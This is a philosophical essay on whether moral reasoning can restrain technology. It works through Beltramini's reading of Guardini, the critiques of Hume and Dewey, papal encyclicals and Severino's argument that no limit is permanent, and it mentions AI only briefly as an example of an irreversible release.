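# Can ethics govern technological power when technology moves faster than moral reason?

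## What does it mean for ethics to govern technology?

The philosophy of technology studies tools, machines and technical systems and their place in human life. One of its long-running disputes is whether moral judgement can still decide what people do with their technical powers, or whether those powers now grow regardless of what anyone thinks right. In *The Government of Evil Machines*, Enrico Beltramini (2021) asked whether ethics can discipline action and control power when technology advances so fast that it "seems almost impossible to keep up with". He answered that it cannot. His argument was prompted by artificial intelligence and is theological, drawing on the German theologian Romano Guardini. He doubted that ethical rules, whether for programmers or for the machines themselves, could stop intelligent machines from endangering human existence. But he applied the argument to technology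 in general, so it has to be tested against other technologies too.

Four centuries ago, Francis Bacon presented the growth of human power over nature as a moral cause. In *The Great Instauration* (1620), his plan for rebuilding the sciences, he announced that he was laying a foundation "of human utility and power". In *The New Organon*, he called it vulgar to want power for oneself at home, more dignified but no less greedy to want it for one's country, and noblest to extend the dominion of the whole human race over the universe. This required knowledge, because, as he wrote in the book's first set of aphorisms, people cannot produce an effect whose cause they do not know. He expected some readers to object that contemplating truth is worthier than any useful result, and replied that truth and utility coincide, and that useful works matter more as pledges of truth than for the comforts they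 bring. In the same preface that promises power, he also asked readers to seek knowledge for the benefit of life, not for profit, fame or superiority over others, and to govern it "in charity". His programme therefore included a moral rule, which he left to his readers to keep.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the confidence lasted well into the nineteenth century, and the turn came with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that bans all machines for fear that they will replace humankind. In the twentieth century, philosophers and social critics such as Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders, Jacques Ellul and Hans Jonas made the critical view the usual one, and some doubted that morality, at least in its traditional form, could still direct what technology had made possible. The encyclopedia adds that most of these critics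 came from the humanities and social sciences and had little first-hand knowledge of engineering, and that many of their successors have taken a more neutral view. This is a reason to check the critics' claims about technology as a whole against particular technologies, though it does not refute those claims.

### Terms

*Views of Technology*, a chapter from the Gifford Lectures on natural theology, defines technology as organised knowledge that ordered systems of people and machines apply to practical tasks. This definition covers hospitals and telephone networks as well as pumps, and includes the institutions that run them. Beltramini defines technology more narrowly, as a form of practice driven by mathematics and logic, and follows the Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino in identifying it with the will to power. His definition largely prejudges whether ethics can govern technology.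 If technology is the will to more power, then anyone who limits it for moral reasons is working against its nature and should expect to fail. The first definition is a better basis for argument because it leaves that question open.

*Technological power* is the capacity to use technology to change the world, including human beings. It usually includes power over other people. The Gifford Lectures quote C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature turns out to be power that some people exercise over others, with nature as its instrument. For example, people who dam a river also gain some control over who has water downstream.

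*Ethics*, in this dispute, means reasoned judgement about right and wrong, together with the rules that follow from it. A *norm* is one of these rules or standards, such as the rule that doctors should not experiment on people without their consent. A *normative constraint* is a limit on action that people accept or enforce because they believe the action is wrong or must be justified. Laws, professional customs and customers' disgust can all be normative constraints. A shortage of money or a law of physics can also stop a project, but neither is a normative constraint.

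*Reason* is the work of finding out what is true and what one ought to do, and *action* is what people will and carry out. In *The Spirit Of The Liturgy* (1918), Guardini used the Greek words *logos* and *ethos* for roughly this pair, and Beltramini adopted them from him. Guardini uses *ethos* to mean will, action and practice, not "ethics". When he writes that ethos has gained primacy over logos, he means that doing now leads knowing in setting the direction of a culture. By "primacy" he meant leadership rather than greater worth, and he expressly denied that knowledge was worth more than action.

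Even with the translation clarified, Guardini and Beltramini classify ethics differently. Guardini placed truth with logos and goodness with ethos, and he named Immanuel Kant as the thinker who gave the will and its moral values precedence over knowledge. Beltramini says that he defines ethics in Kantian terms, yet he places it with logos, as a kind of reasoning meant to guide action. In Guardini's 1918 account, then, an age's great moral earnestness could itself be a symptom of the disorder, whereas Beltramini holds that the disorder has disabled ethics. Anyone who uses Guardini's diagnosis to show that ethics is powerless has to account for this difference.

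### Validity and effect

Whether a moral norm is valid and whether it has any effect are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A norm is valid if there are good reasons for it, and it has an effect if it changes how people act. The norm against reading messages while driving is valid, and hardly anyone disputes it, but it has no effect on a driver who does it anyway. A norm can also have an effect without being valid. In Butler's imaginary country, possessing a machine is a capital crime, and the threat of execution can keep people from building one whether or not the fear behind the ban is justified.

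The dispute about technology is about whether ethics affects what people do. Beltramini asks whether any form of ethics can limit intelligent machines in the long run, setting aside whether an adequate ethics for them exists or could exist. When he writes of the "inadequacy" of ethics near the end, he means that it fails to limit anything, not that its precepts are wrong. A better moral theory, even one that flawlessly proved some technology wrong, would not refute him if people went on to build it. Nor would his claim show that any norm is mistaken or excuse anyone from keeping it. But people more readily keep a norm they believe in, so an argument that destroys belief in a norm may also destroy its effect. Beltramini's case relies partly on this.

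Ethics governs technology only through what people do, as when an engineer turns down a contract or a legislature passes a law because they judge something to be wrong. To show that ethics had an effect, one must therefore show that such judgments caused the outcome, which is hard to infer from the outcome itself. The Gifford Lectures credit public opposition as much as rising costs with stopping plans for new nuclear power plants in almost all Western nations. Checking this would require knowing what the power companies would have done if costs had risen and nobody had objected. The two causes may not be separate, since objections that lead to stricter rules and longer hearings also raise costs. Some opponents may also have been motivated by the price of their houses rather than by ethics. The nuclear case is thus some evidence that ethics can constrain technology, but the evidence is not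 clear, and few other cases offer clearer evidence.

### Preventing, directing, delaying

Ethics can also govern technology to different degrees, and the most demanding is prevention, which keeps a technology out altogether. The Amish, a Christian people in North America, refuse radio, television and cars, and the Gifford Lectures note that they have still prospered in agriculture. Their refusal governs their own conduct but has not stopped other people from using cars. Prevention may cover a household, a country or the world, and it becomes harder as the range widens, because a single builder outside the agreement can undo it.

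People direct a technology when they let it exist but shape its design or use. Laws against air and water pollution, for example, let a factory run but make its owners deal with what it releases. Victor Ferkiss, a political scientist whose work the Gifford Lectures discuss, observed that people could make and enforce such choices only collectively, and that opponents resisted them as an infringement of free enterprise. The norm took hold through politics despite this resistance, as such norms probably usually do.

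Delay is the mildest degree of governance. A new medicine can't be sold until its trials have satisfied a regulator, because people think it wrong to sell patients something untested. Delay gives people time to find out what a technology does, and what they learn may lead them to forbid it, change it or allow it. During a delay, though, nobody can be sure it will end. The halted nuclear plants might count as prevented or postponed, depending on whether anyone resumes the plans.

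Writers who disagree about whether ethics governs technology often mean different degrees of control. Beltramini asks whether any limit can prove insurmountable. By that standard a thirty-year delay is a failure, though people who lived safely through those years might disagree. Pollution laws show that moral concern can direct a technology, but that helps little where a single release cannot be undone. Beltramini thinks this is true of unrestricted general AI (a system able to do any task as well as a human being), because no one will have an effective means of stopping its spread once somebody releases it.

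### The claims and what would count against them

The *strong claim* is that no form of ethics can govern technology in modern culture. Beltramini holds this view, arguing that action now leads and reason follows. Ellul, as the Gifford Lectures present him, comes close to it because he thought that technical society absorbs any opposition.

The *conditional claim* is that ethics fails to govern technology under specific conditions, such as speed, ignorance or rivalry, and could succeed if these conditions changed. Jonas is closer to this view. He thought technology moved too fast for people to correct it by trial and error, but he still called for a new ethic to deal with it.

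Those who deny both claims hold that moral norms already partly determine what people build, how and when, and that neither modern culture nor any of these conditions removes that influence in general. The Gifford Lectures lean toward this view, arguing that historical studies do not support the idea that technical development is inevitable. In some cases, political and social factors affected which of the competing designs won.

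The strong claim covers every form of ethics, so one good counterexample would damage it. The example would have to be a technology that people in a modern society had the means and the motive to build, but gave up, altered or delayed because they thought it wrong. A defender can reply that the restraint will eventually give way, or that it served somebody's power. Both replies have some force, but if no stretch of time is ever long enough, no record could count against the claim, and it rests entirely on the philosophical argument behind it. A critic must then challenge the premises, asking whether modern culture really does put action before reason, and whether ethics would lose its effect if it did. Evidence for the claim is also hard to interpret. The Gifford Lectures warn that unrelieved pessimism fulfils itself, because people who are convinced that nothing can be done will not try.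 Where that has happened, the failure of ethics is weak evidence that it had to fail.

Two kinds of evidence would count against the conditional claim. If restraint held even though a technology moved fast or rivals pressed ahead with it, that condition would not be decisive. If norms failed for a slow, well-understood technology that no one was racing to build, that would suggest that the problem is deeper, in line with the strong claim. Speed, ignorance and rivalry also need separate tests, since one may matter a great deal and another hardly at all.

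The strongest evidence against the claim that ethics can govern technology would be a record in which moral objections gave way whenever the gain in power was large. The claim would also be weaker if the apparent successes of ethics had other causes, such as high cost, poor performance or a lack of buyers. Codes of ethics and declarations support the claim only if they changed somebody's conduct.

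Some of the disagreement comes from how closely people study technology. The Gifford Lectures cite a survey of journal articles in which philosophers, and historians of broad trends, often claimed that technology determines history, while scholars who studied particular technologies in detail were usually aware of the many interests that had shaped them. Both approaches can mislead. A broad view can make thousands of separate decisions look like a single force, while a historian studying one machine in detail may document a real choice between two designs and never notice that nobody considered doing without the machine.

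## Has action come to dominate reason?

Beltramini's case for the strong claim rests on a history of European culture that Guardini sketched in 1918, in a chapter about Catholic worship. Guardini wrote that morally energetic people often find the liturgy (the Church's official public prayer) disappointing, because it gives them few motives or ideas to take into the factory or the laboratory. He agreed that it gives few, but thought it worked more slowly, by forming a person's basic attitude to God, and that someone with the right attitude would do what was right when the time came. More generally, he believed that truth should first form people, who would then act well, and that modern Europe had reversed this order.

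### Guardini's history of knowledge and will

Guardini wrote that the Middle Ages, "in philosophy at least", ranked knowledge above will. His evidence was how medieval thinkers settled stock questions, such as whether eternal happiness consists in contemplating God or in loving him, and whether theology is a pure science or aims to make people better. He also noted that they ranked the contemplative life above the active one. As social evidence, a footnote adds that nobody founded active religious orders for women until the seventeenth century, and then against universal opposition.

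In his account, the change began when the institutions that had held medieval life together broke up. Individuals became more independent and began to question knowledge itself. As they grew less sure of what they could know, action came to matter more. Science changed too. Scholars had once absorbed and discussed truths they regarded as guaranteed, but now they restlessly investigated doubtful ones.

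Kant gave the shift its philosophical form. As Guardini read him, Kant confined the understanding to what the senses can verify, so it cannot establish whether God or the soul exists. People believe in both because the moral will cannot function without them, so a belief about what is real rests on what the will requires. Kant meant a pure will, conceived logically. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Arthur Schopenhauer and Eduard von Hartmann replaced it with a psychological will, and Friedrich Nietzsche proclaimed the will to power and counted as true whatever makes life sound and noble. Guardini saw the outcome as pragmatism, which he took to be the view that a principle is true if it benefits life and practical affairs. But Charles Peirce, the American who founded pragmatism, published its central maxim in 1878, some years before Nietzsche wrote of the will to power, and he credited Kant and the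 habits of the laboratory.

Guardini objected that the will can produce things but is blind, so people who base their lives on it grope about and never come to rest. He saw signs of this way of living in the worship of success, in an exaggerated sense of the value of time, and in the suspicion, now found even among Catholics, that contemplative monks were idling. He thought it had gone furthest in America.

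The knowledge he wanted to lead the culture was the contemplation of truths that hold whether or not they are useful, and for him these were the dogmas of the Church. He wasn't asking for rule by intellectuals, and in another footnote he complained that "pure comprehension" had dominated the previous half-century. Someone who rejects the dogmas can still accept part of his point, that an action's success does not show it was worth doing.

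### From worship to machines

Guardini turned to machines in *Letters from Lake Como*, which he wrote between 1923 and 1925 on visits to northern Italy, where his mother lived. Industry had arrived there later than in Germany, so he could watch it replace an older way of life. He compared a sailing boat, whose crew must attend to wind and water, with a steamer, whose crew can largely ignore them. The loss saddened him. But when a man protested that the land would have to stay poor, and its people emigrate, to satisfy Guardini's romantic needs, Guardini admitted that the man was right. He concluded that Christians must first say yes to their age, and that they needed a stronger, more considered and more human technology, not less of it.

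*The End of the Modern World* (1950) is darker. Guardini divided history into the medieval world, the modern world and an age still to come. In a passage quoted by the Catholic Education Resource Center, he wrote that people would either turn their mastery of nature to good or come to an end. In *Power and Responsibility*, published a year later, he asked how people could use power without losing their humanity. He did not think they could give it up. The Oasis Center has published a similar reading of Genesis, in which God gives people power over nature as an obligation to rule as well as a right.

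The worry had moved from truth to power. The two are connected because, if no truth stands above the will, people have no measure for how much power is enough or what it is for. But Guardini still thought his readers could do something about this problem.

### Beltramini's argument, premise by premise

Beltramini drew a more hopeless conclusion. Beltramini describes his article as a "loose application" of Guardini, and even its name for the final stage of the story, "absolute modernity", comes from the Swiss theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar, who applied the phrase to Guardini's view. The argument runs as follows:

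1. Ethics is a form of reason.
2. Its task is to direct action, and it aims to keep reason ahead of action.
3. In technological culture the order has reversed, and action now leads reason.
4. Ethics therefore cannot direct action in such a culture.
5. Advanced AI is a product of this culture, so no form of ethics can restrain it in the long run. This applies to rules for the people who build and use the machines ("roboethics") and to rules inside the machines themselves ("machine ethics").

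The first premise is true of only part of ethics. Beltramini defines ethics as the application of rules and normative theories. But a nurse who would never read a patient's private letters is not usually applying a rule; her upbringing and training have made her that kind of person. Guardini expected the liturgy to shape people in this way, so the conclusion that no form of ethics can help leaves out the kind he relied on. Beltramini also wavers about what ethics is. Near the end he writes that ethical limits on technology are ineffective unless they are subordinate to a rationale that restrains power. This distinguishes ethics from logos and suggests that ethics could work with such a rationale behind it, which is the conditional claim.

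The first half of premise 2 is unobjectionable, but the argument depends mainly on the second half, that ethics aims to keep reason ahead of action. If ethics succeeds only where reason leads, and reason no longer leads, then ethics has failed by definition, and there is no need to examine any actual attempt at restraint. Similarly, if a parliament is defined as the body that rules a country, then a country ruled by its president has no working parliament, even if the deputies have just voted down half the president's budget. Guardini's primacy is about what sets the direction of a culture, but a limit can hold without setting the direction of anything. To reach step 4 without the loaded definition, Beltramini would have to show that reason cannot limit what it does not lead, and he does not try to.

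The fact that reason does not lead also does not show that it cannot. On Beltramini's own account the order has already changed once, so he needs a reason why it could not change back. One of his reasons is that the nature of action has become will to power and no longer accepts rational limits, but this only restates premise 3 in stronger words. The other, which he takes from Severino, is that every limit must eventually fall once people believe that nothing is permanent. That is a separate argument, because its strength does not depend on whether knowledge ever led.

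Premise 3 is a historical claim, and Beltramini gives two conflicting accounts of it. In one section he writes that a calculating form of reason "orients and dominates" the pursuit of technological power, and in the next he writes that action dominates reason. The accounts can be reconciled if he means that people calculate very well how to do things but hardly ask what they are doing them for. That describes an engineering firm more plausibly than the claim that reason has lost all influence. But whether the premise is true then depends on how often people still reason about ends, and whether anyone acts on their conclusions.

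The date of the reversal is also unclear. In Guardini's chapter, the will has taken precedence over reason by Kant's time, in the eighteenth century, and science is already part of the restless new order. Beltramini says reason still led throughout the scientific age and lost its place only in the technological age. Yet he traces the cause to a "nominalist" emphasis on the will, and nominalism was a late medieval school of philosophy. A slow change could span all these centuries, but a cause that could have begun in any of them is hard to test against events.

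Guardini's medieval evidence is about philosophers and monks, and even they took both sides of his stock questions. The Franciscan John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, ranked the will above the intellect. What theologians taught about happiness is also weak evidence of how a miller or a prince made decisions. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, and armies kept using them. This is only one case, but a moral rule failed to govern a useful weapon in the age when knowledge supposedly led. Beltramini doesn't compare the two ages, although his argument depends on that comparison.

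For the modern period, Guardini offers observations about haste and ambition that many readers will recognise but nobody could measure from his description. On the other side, Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, after Kant, following a long moral campaign against a profitable business, although historians dispute how far economic interests helped. This counts against Beltramini's use of Guardini, because it suggests that people in an age of will can restrain power for moral reasons. It does not refute Guardini himself, who thought great moral energy was typical of such an age.

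The last step, to AI, has further problems. A speed limiter caps a lorry's speed whatever the driver believes about truth, and a working rule inside a machine would constrain it in a similar way. A cultural reversal could weaken that rule only through the people who design or remove it. Beltramini avoids this objection by defining intelligent machines as free to follow or ignore the software that carries their norms, so here too a definition settles much of the question. He also argues that programmers may make an AI safe but cannot stop someone else from altering it. This is a serious point about how software spreads and how people with a copy behave, but it does not depend on Guardini's ideas. It would apply even in a contemplative culture if one person with a copy wanted to do harm, and it supports the conditional claim.

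### Two rival views: Hume and Dewey

The Scottish philosopher David Hume would have rejected this story, because he thought reason had never led. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that we use reason to compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and to trace causes and effects, but that neither gives anyone a motive. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and without that wish the sum would not move him to act. Reason can reveal that a desire rests on a false belief or that a plan won't achieve its aim, but it cannot determine what people ultimately want. Since moral judgements do move people to act, Hume concluded that they cannot come from reason alone and must come from feeling.

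If Hume is right, premise 1 is false and premise 3 describes no loss. Ethics has always depended on feelings such as sympathy and shame, which compete with ambition and greed as motives of the same kind. Whether ethics governs technology depends on how strong these feelings are, how widely people share them and whether institutions give them force. Ethics could still fail to govern technology, but a reversal between reason and action would not be the cause.

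Guardini could accept much of this. He too thought that the will needs guidance from outside itself, and his claim was about what leads a culture, not how a single motive works. People in one society may ask whether what they want is good and accept that the answer can go against them, while people in another may treat wanting something and succeeding at it as answer enough. Hume can describe this as a difference in feelings, since some people care about truth more than others do, but the difference remains. His real disagreement with Guardini is about whether there are truths about the good that reason can discover. On restraint, Hume's view is the more hopeful, because if the modern reversal is a change in what people care about, they may come to care about other things.

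The American philosopher John Dewey attacked the ranking of contemplation above practice. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he argued that philosophers had adopted it for bad reasons. Practical work is risky and its results are never certain, so they looked for safety in unchanging truths, and the Greeks among them lived in a society that left manual work to people of lower standing. He thought experimental science had since shown that people come to know the world by acting on it, not by looking on. A chemist finds out what a substance is by heating it, mixing it and seeing what happens. Inquiry is then a kind of action, and an idea is a plan for doing something and watching the result, so logos and ethos are not two separate things that could change places.

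Dewey saw much the same problem as Beltramini does, that people apply great intelligence to means and very little to ends, but he explained it differently. He thought people had applied the experimental method to machines and left their purposes to custom, dogma and class interest. He wanted them to treat value judgements as hypotheses too, acting on them and revising them in light of the results. This would require more inquiry rather than a return to contemplation.

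Guardini could reply that a test needs a standard. If people judge a purpose by its consequences, someone has to say which consequences are good. Dewey answered that nobody starts from nothing, and that people correct some of their purposes by others, as scientists correct one belief using the rest. That seems right for a factory whose owners can change it next year. It is less reassuring where one bad trial would leave nobody able to make the correction, and there Guardini has a good reason to want the question of purpose settled first. He could add that Dewey's experimental method depends on people accepting results they did not want. A researcher who reports that her promising drug doesn't work is letting truth overrule will, and nobody would learn from experiments if researchers stopped doing this. Dewey gives a better account of how scientists learn, but his method still needs something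 like the priority of truth over will that Guardini defended.

### Guardini's remedy and the complaint against it

Beltramini remarks that Guardini never really offered a solution, but Guardini did make a proposal, about persons rather than rules. In *Das Ende der Neuzeit*, the German original of *The End of the Modern World*, Guardini (1950) named two virtues that the coming age would need. The first was a serious search for truth, which meant asking what lies behind the talk of progress and accepting the responsibility that comes with the new situation. The second was the courage to resist, without theatrics, the chaos that grows within human works.

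He also called for asceticism, or self-denial practiced to gain self-control. Crisis Magazine's *Asceticism* quotes him as describing it as a "refusal to capitulate" to barbarism, in which the decisive fight takes place inside each person. He thought only people who have won their freedom in this fight can decide with proper gravity about matters that affect everything. The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age* contrasts the new kind of person he hoped for with Nietzsche's Superman. Both would gain power over their own power, but the Superman would do so to let power flourish without constraint, and would dismiss Christian humility as weakness.

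Guardini's proposal fits his 1918 chapter, in which truth guides action by forming the people who act. Self-mastery could also matter in practice, since an engineer who can bear to lose money and reputation is better able to turn down a contract. But Guardini did not explain how a few such people would prevail over everyone else. He expected most of public opinion to oppose the courage he asked for, and if it does, the people who have that courage will usually be outvoted.

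Von Balthasar, who admired Guardini and wrote a book about him, thought the difficulty went deeper. Guardini wanted a culture that accepted the machine and corrected it from a Christian standpoint, but von Balthasar complained that this firm vision had no foundation. Guardini himself had written that the older Christian culture was gone and that the machine was destroying the traditions that had carried it. That left the inner life of individual believers to build on. But in 1918 he had blamed modern individualism for weakening people's hold on truth, so his remedy seems to have depended on part of what he thought was wrong. Von Balthasar asked whether one could dismiss Guardini as a dreamer, but instead called him a man of resistance who ought to have rejected the bourgeois world more decisively.

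Roland Millare, a more recent interpreter, holds that Guardini worked out a sound union of faith and modern culture but that the West ignored it. Von Balthasar doubted that it was sound. His complaint matters most if the remedy requires a whole Christian culture. It matters less if a smaller number of people with the right character, in the right positions, would be enough, but Guardini never showed that they would be.

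### What two popes made of him

Guardini's most influential heirs, the popes, have tried to supply what he left out. In his encyclical *Laudato Si'*, a formal letter of Church teaching, Pope Francis (2015) borrowed Guardini's description of a "technological mind" that sees nature as raw material to hammer into shape. Fair Observer's *From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas* notes that he also quoted Guardini's remark that people today have not learned to use power well. Francis is at times as bleak as Beltramini. He feared that life was becoming a surrender to conditions that technology imposes, and that people no longer had "genuine ethical horizons" to appeal to. Yet two paragraphs later he wrote that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology", and that this sometimes happens, as when cooperatives of small producers choose less polluting methods.

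Francis asked people to slow down, though not to return to the Stone Age. He wanted civil authorities to protect small farmers with firm measures and sometimes to restrain those with greater wealth. He also declined to pass a general judgement on genetically modified crops, because they differ so much from one another. Here he was closer to the historians of particular machines than to Beltramini, who holds that all technology has a single purpose. His example of the cooperatives is modest, because a small group changing its methods does not show that a whole society could give up a large gain. The cooperatives may also have had commercial reasons, but if they did not, even this small case counts against the strong claim.

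Francis was more cautious about the law. He wrote that when a culture no longer upholds objective truth or universally valid principles, people see laws only as arbitrary impositions or obstacles to avoid. Beltramini could agree, but he concludes that limits are futile, while Francis concludes that laws need support from education, a change in how people live and a spirituality that resists technical thinking. Francis treats the primacy of action as a habit that people have acquired and could lose, whereas Beltramini thinks it is now part of what action is. Nothing in the 1918 chapter shows that Beltramini is right, and Guardini's later proposals make sense only if Francis is right.

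*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, discusses institutions in more depth. Fair Observer finds in it an echo of Guardini's worries about power. Leo applies to the digital economy the old Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local bodies can do for themselves. He argues that the highest authority in the digital world is no longer the state but the large companies that control data and expertise and set the terms on which people get access and are seen. He wants independent checks on these companies, openness about their algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress, and he makes states and international institutions responsible for ensuring fair rules and effective safeguards. This partly answers the objection that Guardini relied on private virtue, because rules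 enforced from outside can bind a company even if its directors lack self-mastery.

Rules still need people who want them and keep them in force. The Vatican text quotes an earlier statement that it would be vain to proclaim human rights without doing everything to make people respect them. Leo warns that governments may declare rights only formally while technology advances and violations continue, and he traces this danger to a loss of belief in any foundation that makes rights universal. Following Francis, he answers that people can use reason to find values that hold for everyone if they seriously examine human nature. If they give up that inquiry, those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps with the apparent consent of a frightened or manipulated public. This argument applies Guardini's 1918 ordering of truth before will to politics, and it requires that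 human nature contain something lasting for reason to find.

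## If no truth is permanent, can any limit on technology hold?

Leo's argument depends on human nature containing something lasting. Emanuele Severino (1929–2020), from whom Beltramini took the idea of technology as will to power, thought that people in the modern West could no longer consistently believe in anything lasting. In *Technics, Nihilism, Truth*, the English text of a 1998 lecture in Moscow, Severino (2011) argued that if everything passes away, any prohibition can too. He saw no reason why people who believe this should respect a limit they can break.

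### The fall of the immutables

The argument starts from an idea that Severino traced to the Greeks, that things come out of nothing and go back into nothing. A house doesn't exist before someone builds it, and it no longer exists after it burns down. Severino called this *becoming* and said that Western people treat it as the most obvious fact.

It is also frightening, and the Greeks found a remedy in *episteme*, which he explained as knowledge that "stands upon" events. It is truth that nobody can dispute and everything must conform to. From it came what he called the *immutables*, such as God, natural law and the moral law. As long as people believed in them, they could judge an action against something that no action could change.

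In Severino's view, this remedy clashed with the belief in becoming. An eternal law applies to everything that will ever exist, including things that do not exist yet. Something about those things is therefore already settled, so they are not truly nothing, and their arrival brings nothing really new. Anyone who believes in the eternal law must then treat becoming as mere appearance. Over the past century and a half, philosophers noticed the conflict, kept the belief in becoming and gave up the eternal. Nietzsche's "death of God" is the best-known statement of this choice.

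If no truth is permanent, a moral prohibition can pass away just as it came into being. It may be strong for now, but nobody can show that it had to exist or must remain. Severino asked why anyone should condemn the violation of "limits that let themselves get violated", and argued that people who believe things come into being and pass away have no answer. He regarded technology guided by modern science as the strongest means people have of creating and destroying things, and he held that it aims to increase that power indefinitely. On this view, technology meets obstacles, but none that it could not in principle overcome.

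Severino's step from an eternal law to the denial of becoming is doubtful. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees even in triangles nobody has drawn yet, but this does not determine which triangles people will draw. A moral law could likewise hold for every machine anyone will ever build without determining which machines those will be. Severino's reasoning works better against a God who has already decided every event than against a law about what people ought to do, since such a law leaves open whether they will do it. He did say that the lecture gave only the basic structure of the argument.

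Severino's history is also less settled than he made it sound. Pitari's introduction for English readers, *Emanuele Severino and the lógos of téchne*, supports it with an entry in the Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy on powerful twentieth-century movements, associated with the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that deny there are substantive necessary truths. But the same entry calls the urge to find necessity behind apparent chance "permanent", which suggests that the dispute continues. Severino compared the old truth to a dead leaf still hanging from its branch. Many people still believe in it, and that belief can affect how they act.

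### How the tool becomes the goal

Severino also had an argument from conflict, which relies less on metaphysics. Capitalists, democrats, communists and Christians all regard technology as a tool for their own purposes. Even Christian charity needs it to reach poor people all over the world. But these groups want incompatible things, and each must keep its technology powerful enough to prevail over the others. If a group's values weaken its technology, the group must set them aside or lose. In time, strengthening the technology takes priority over the group's original purpose. Severino predicted that people would eventually make profits and promote democracy in order to increase technological power, and only for as long as doing so increased it.

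His example was the Soviet Union. He thought Marxist doctrine had hampered Soviet technology much more than capitalism had hampered its own. To save that technology, which included a nuclear arsenal able to destroy the planet, the state had to give up bit by bit the socialism it was meant to serve. He expected technology to displace capitalism, democracy and Christianity in the same way.

The example is more complicated than this. By the end of 1996, two years before the lecture, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given Russia the nuclear warheads left on their territory. They were under pressure and received money and security assurances in return, so they were hardly acting on ethics alone. But governments that gave up such weapons did not treat greater technological power as their highest aim.

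The reasoning also has a gap, because people can need more and more of a means without wanting it for its own sake. A family saving for a house may refuse every other expense for years, but it stops saving when it has the money. Severino could answer that rivals never reach this point, because each has to keep up with the other. In that case the rivalry removes the stopping point, and a treaty that ended the rivalry would restore it, which is the conditional claim. Severino also said that technology can become the highest end only because the old truth is fading. But rivalry does not require that, since armies that presumably believed in an eternal law kept using crossbows after the 1139 ban.

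He had a further reason to think the reversal would last. In a 1988 passage quoted in *La tecnologia come compimento del diritto*, he wrote that it is itself an ideological belief that man should have technology at his disposal, because man in his deepest essence is technology, that is, will to power. In the Moscow lecture he said that the West has always understood humans as beings who coordinate means to reach ends, and that technology is this ability. But people who coordinate means can still have enough of them, as when a cook stops because dinner is ready.

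### Does a limit have to last for ever?

Severino's first argument shows at most that any limit on technology can fall. It does not follow that limits are useless, or even that each of them will fall. A ban with a hypothetical 2% chance of failing each year, however long it has already lasted, has a 0.98ⁿ chance of surviving *n* years. That is about 67% for 20 years, about 13% for 100 years and less than 2% for 200. The ban will almost certainly fail some day, but on average it will last fifty years.

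If people can repair the harm, a ban's value depends on how much of the time it is in force. Suppose a ban forbids factories to empty a certain waste into a river, and the authorities need two years to restore the ban after each failure. If it holds for an average of fifty years between failures, it is in force about 96% of the time. It would still be worth having for the people who fish in the river, even though it isn't permanent.

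The same 2% yearly risk is much more serious when a single breach is final, as it might be with an engineered germ that nobody could recall. The chance of a breach within a century is about 87%, and halving the yearly risk to 1% still leaves a chance of about 63%. Severino is partly right, because a limit that protects most people for most of their lives may still fail humanity in the end. Beltramini's warning about a single release of unrestricted AI concerns this kind of irreversible breach, and it is more convincing than his claim about technology in general. Even so, the years before a breach have some value, since people can use them to prepare a vaccine or make the ban harder to break.

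The yearly risk can also change. If it starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth of its value every year, the ban has about an 82% chance of never failing, even though it could fail in any year. A norm can grow stronger with age because people brought up with it would be ashamed to break it, but it can also grow weaker, for example when the equipment needed to break it becomes cheap. A theory of becoming will not help much in predicting which will happen, because that depends on the particular norm and technology.

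### Norms without eternal foundations

Many philosophers would reject Severino's assumption that a norm needs an eternal foundation. Fallibilists hold that people can have good reasons for a belief that may still turn out to be wrong. An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge closes it without being certain that it would collapse, and drivers have good reason to obey her. Fallibilists can also cite Severino's own view of science. He said that modern science was no longer presented as absolute truth, only as a body of hypotheses open to revision, yet he thought it guided the greatest power on earth. If people can build a reactor on provisional knowledge, being provisional does not by itself make moral knowledge useless.

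Contractualists base morality on what people can justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suppose a company wants to test a new pesticide upstream from a town without telling anyone. The townspeople could reasonably reject any principle that allowed this, so the test would be wrong, whether or not anything in the universe lasts for ever.

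Severino would probably have answered that the townspeople have one will and the company another, and that the stronger of the two prevails. In the lecture he said that once absolute truth declines, the worth of a cultural movement is its power to force its aims on others. Pitari illustrates this with Redbeard, the pseudonymous author of a nineteenth-century tract called *Might Is Right*, who held that nature contains no rights and that the powerful decide what is right. Pitari asks what argument people who share this picture of nature can offer against Redbeard. He also cites a story by George Saunders in which, as he retells it, scientists torture dozens of people to perfect drugs that will secure humankind's well-being forever. He asks how anyone could justify stopping them.

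Contractualists can answer the story by saying that each victim could reasonably reject a principle that let others torture him for their own benefit, however many people benefited. Redbeard is harder to answer, because he does not care whether he can justify himself to anyone. But a man like that would not care about an eternal law either. Winning does not show that the stronger side was right, so Severino's reply concerns whether a norm is effective, not whether it is valid. He has a point that a norm without force, habit or shame behind it will not stop someone who gains by breaking it. But that was already true when nearly everyone believed in the immutables, and it gives no reason to think that the will to build is always the stronger one.

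Anyone who wants to bring the immutables back must consider why people gave them up. Severino thought that modern philosophy, by denying every eternal truth, had made absolutism and totalitarianism unthinkable. In *Téchne: The Roots of Violence*, which Pitari quotes, he wrote that contemporary culture condemns "definitive truth" as the theoretical side of violence, because ruling classes used it to make their own convictions look untouchable. If someone proposed to restrain engineers in the name of an eternal law, people would ask who may state that law and how to correct mistakes in it.

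### Can law still command technology?

If norms are only expressions of will, a lawyer may reply that law is a strong will. The Italian jurist Natalino Irti argued roughly this against Severino at a conference in Catania on 8 February 2000. *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* (Irti and Severino, 2001) continues their debate over whether anyone can regulate technology or whether technology has itself become the rule of our world.

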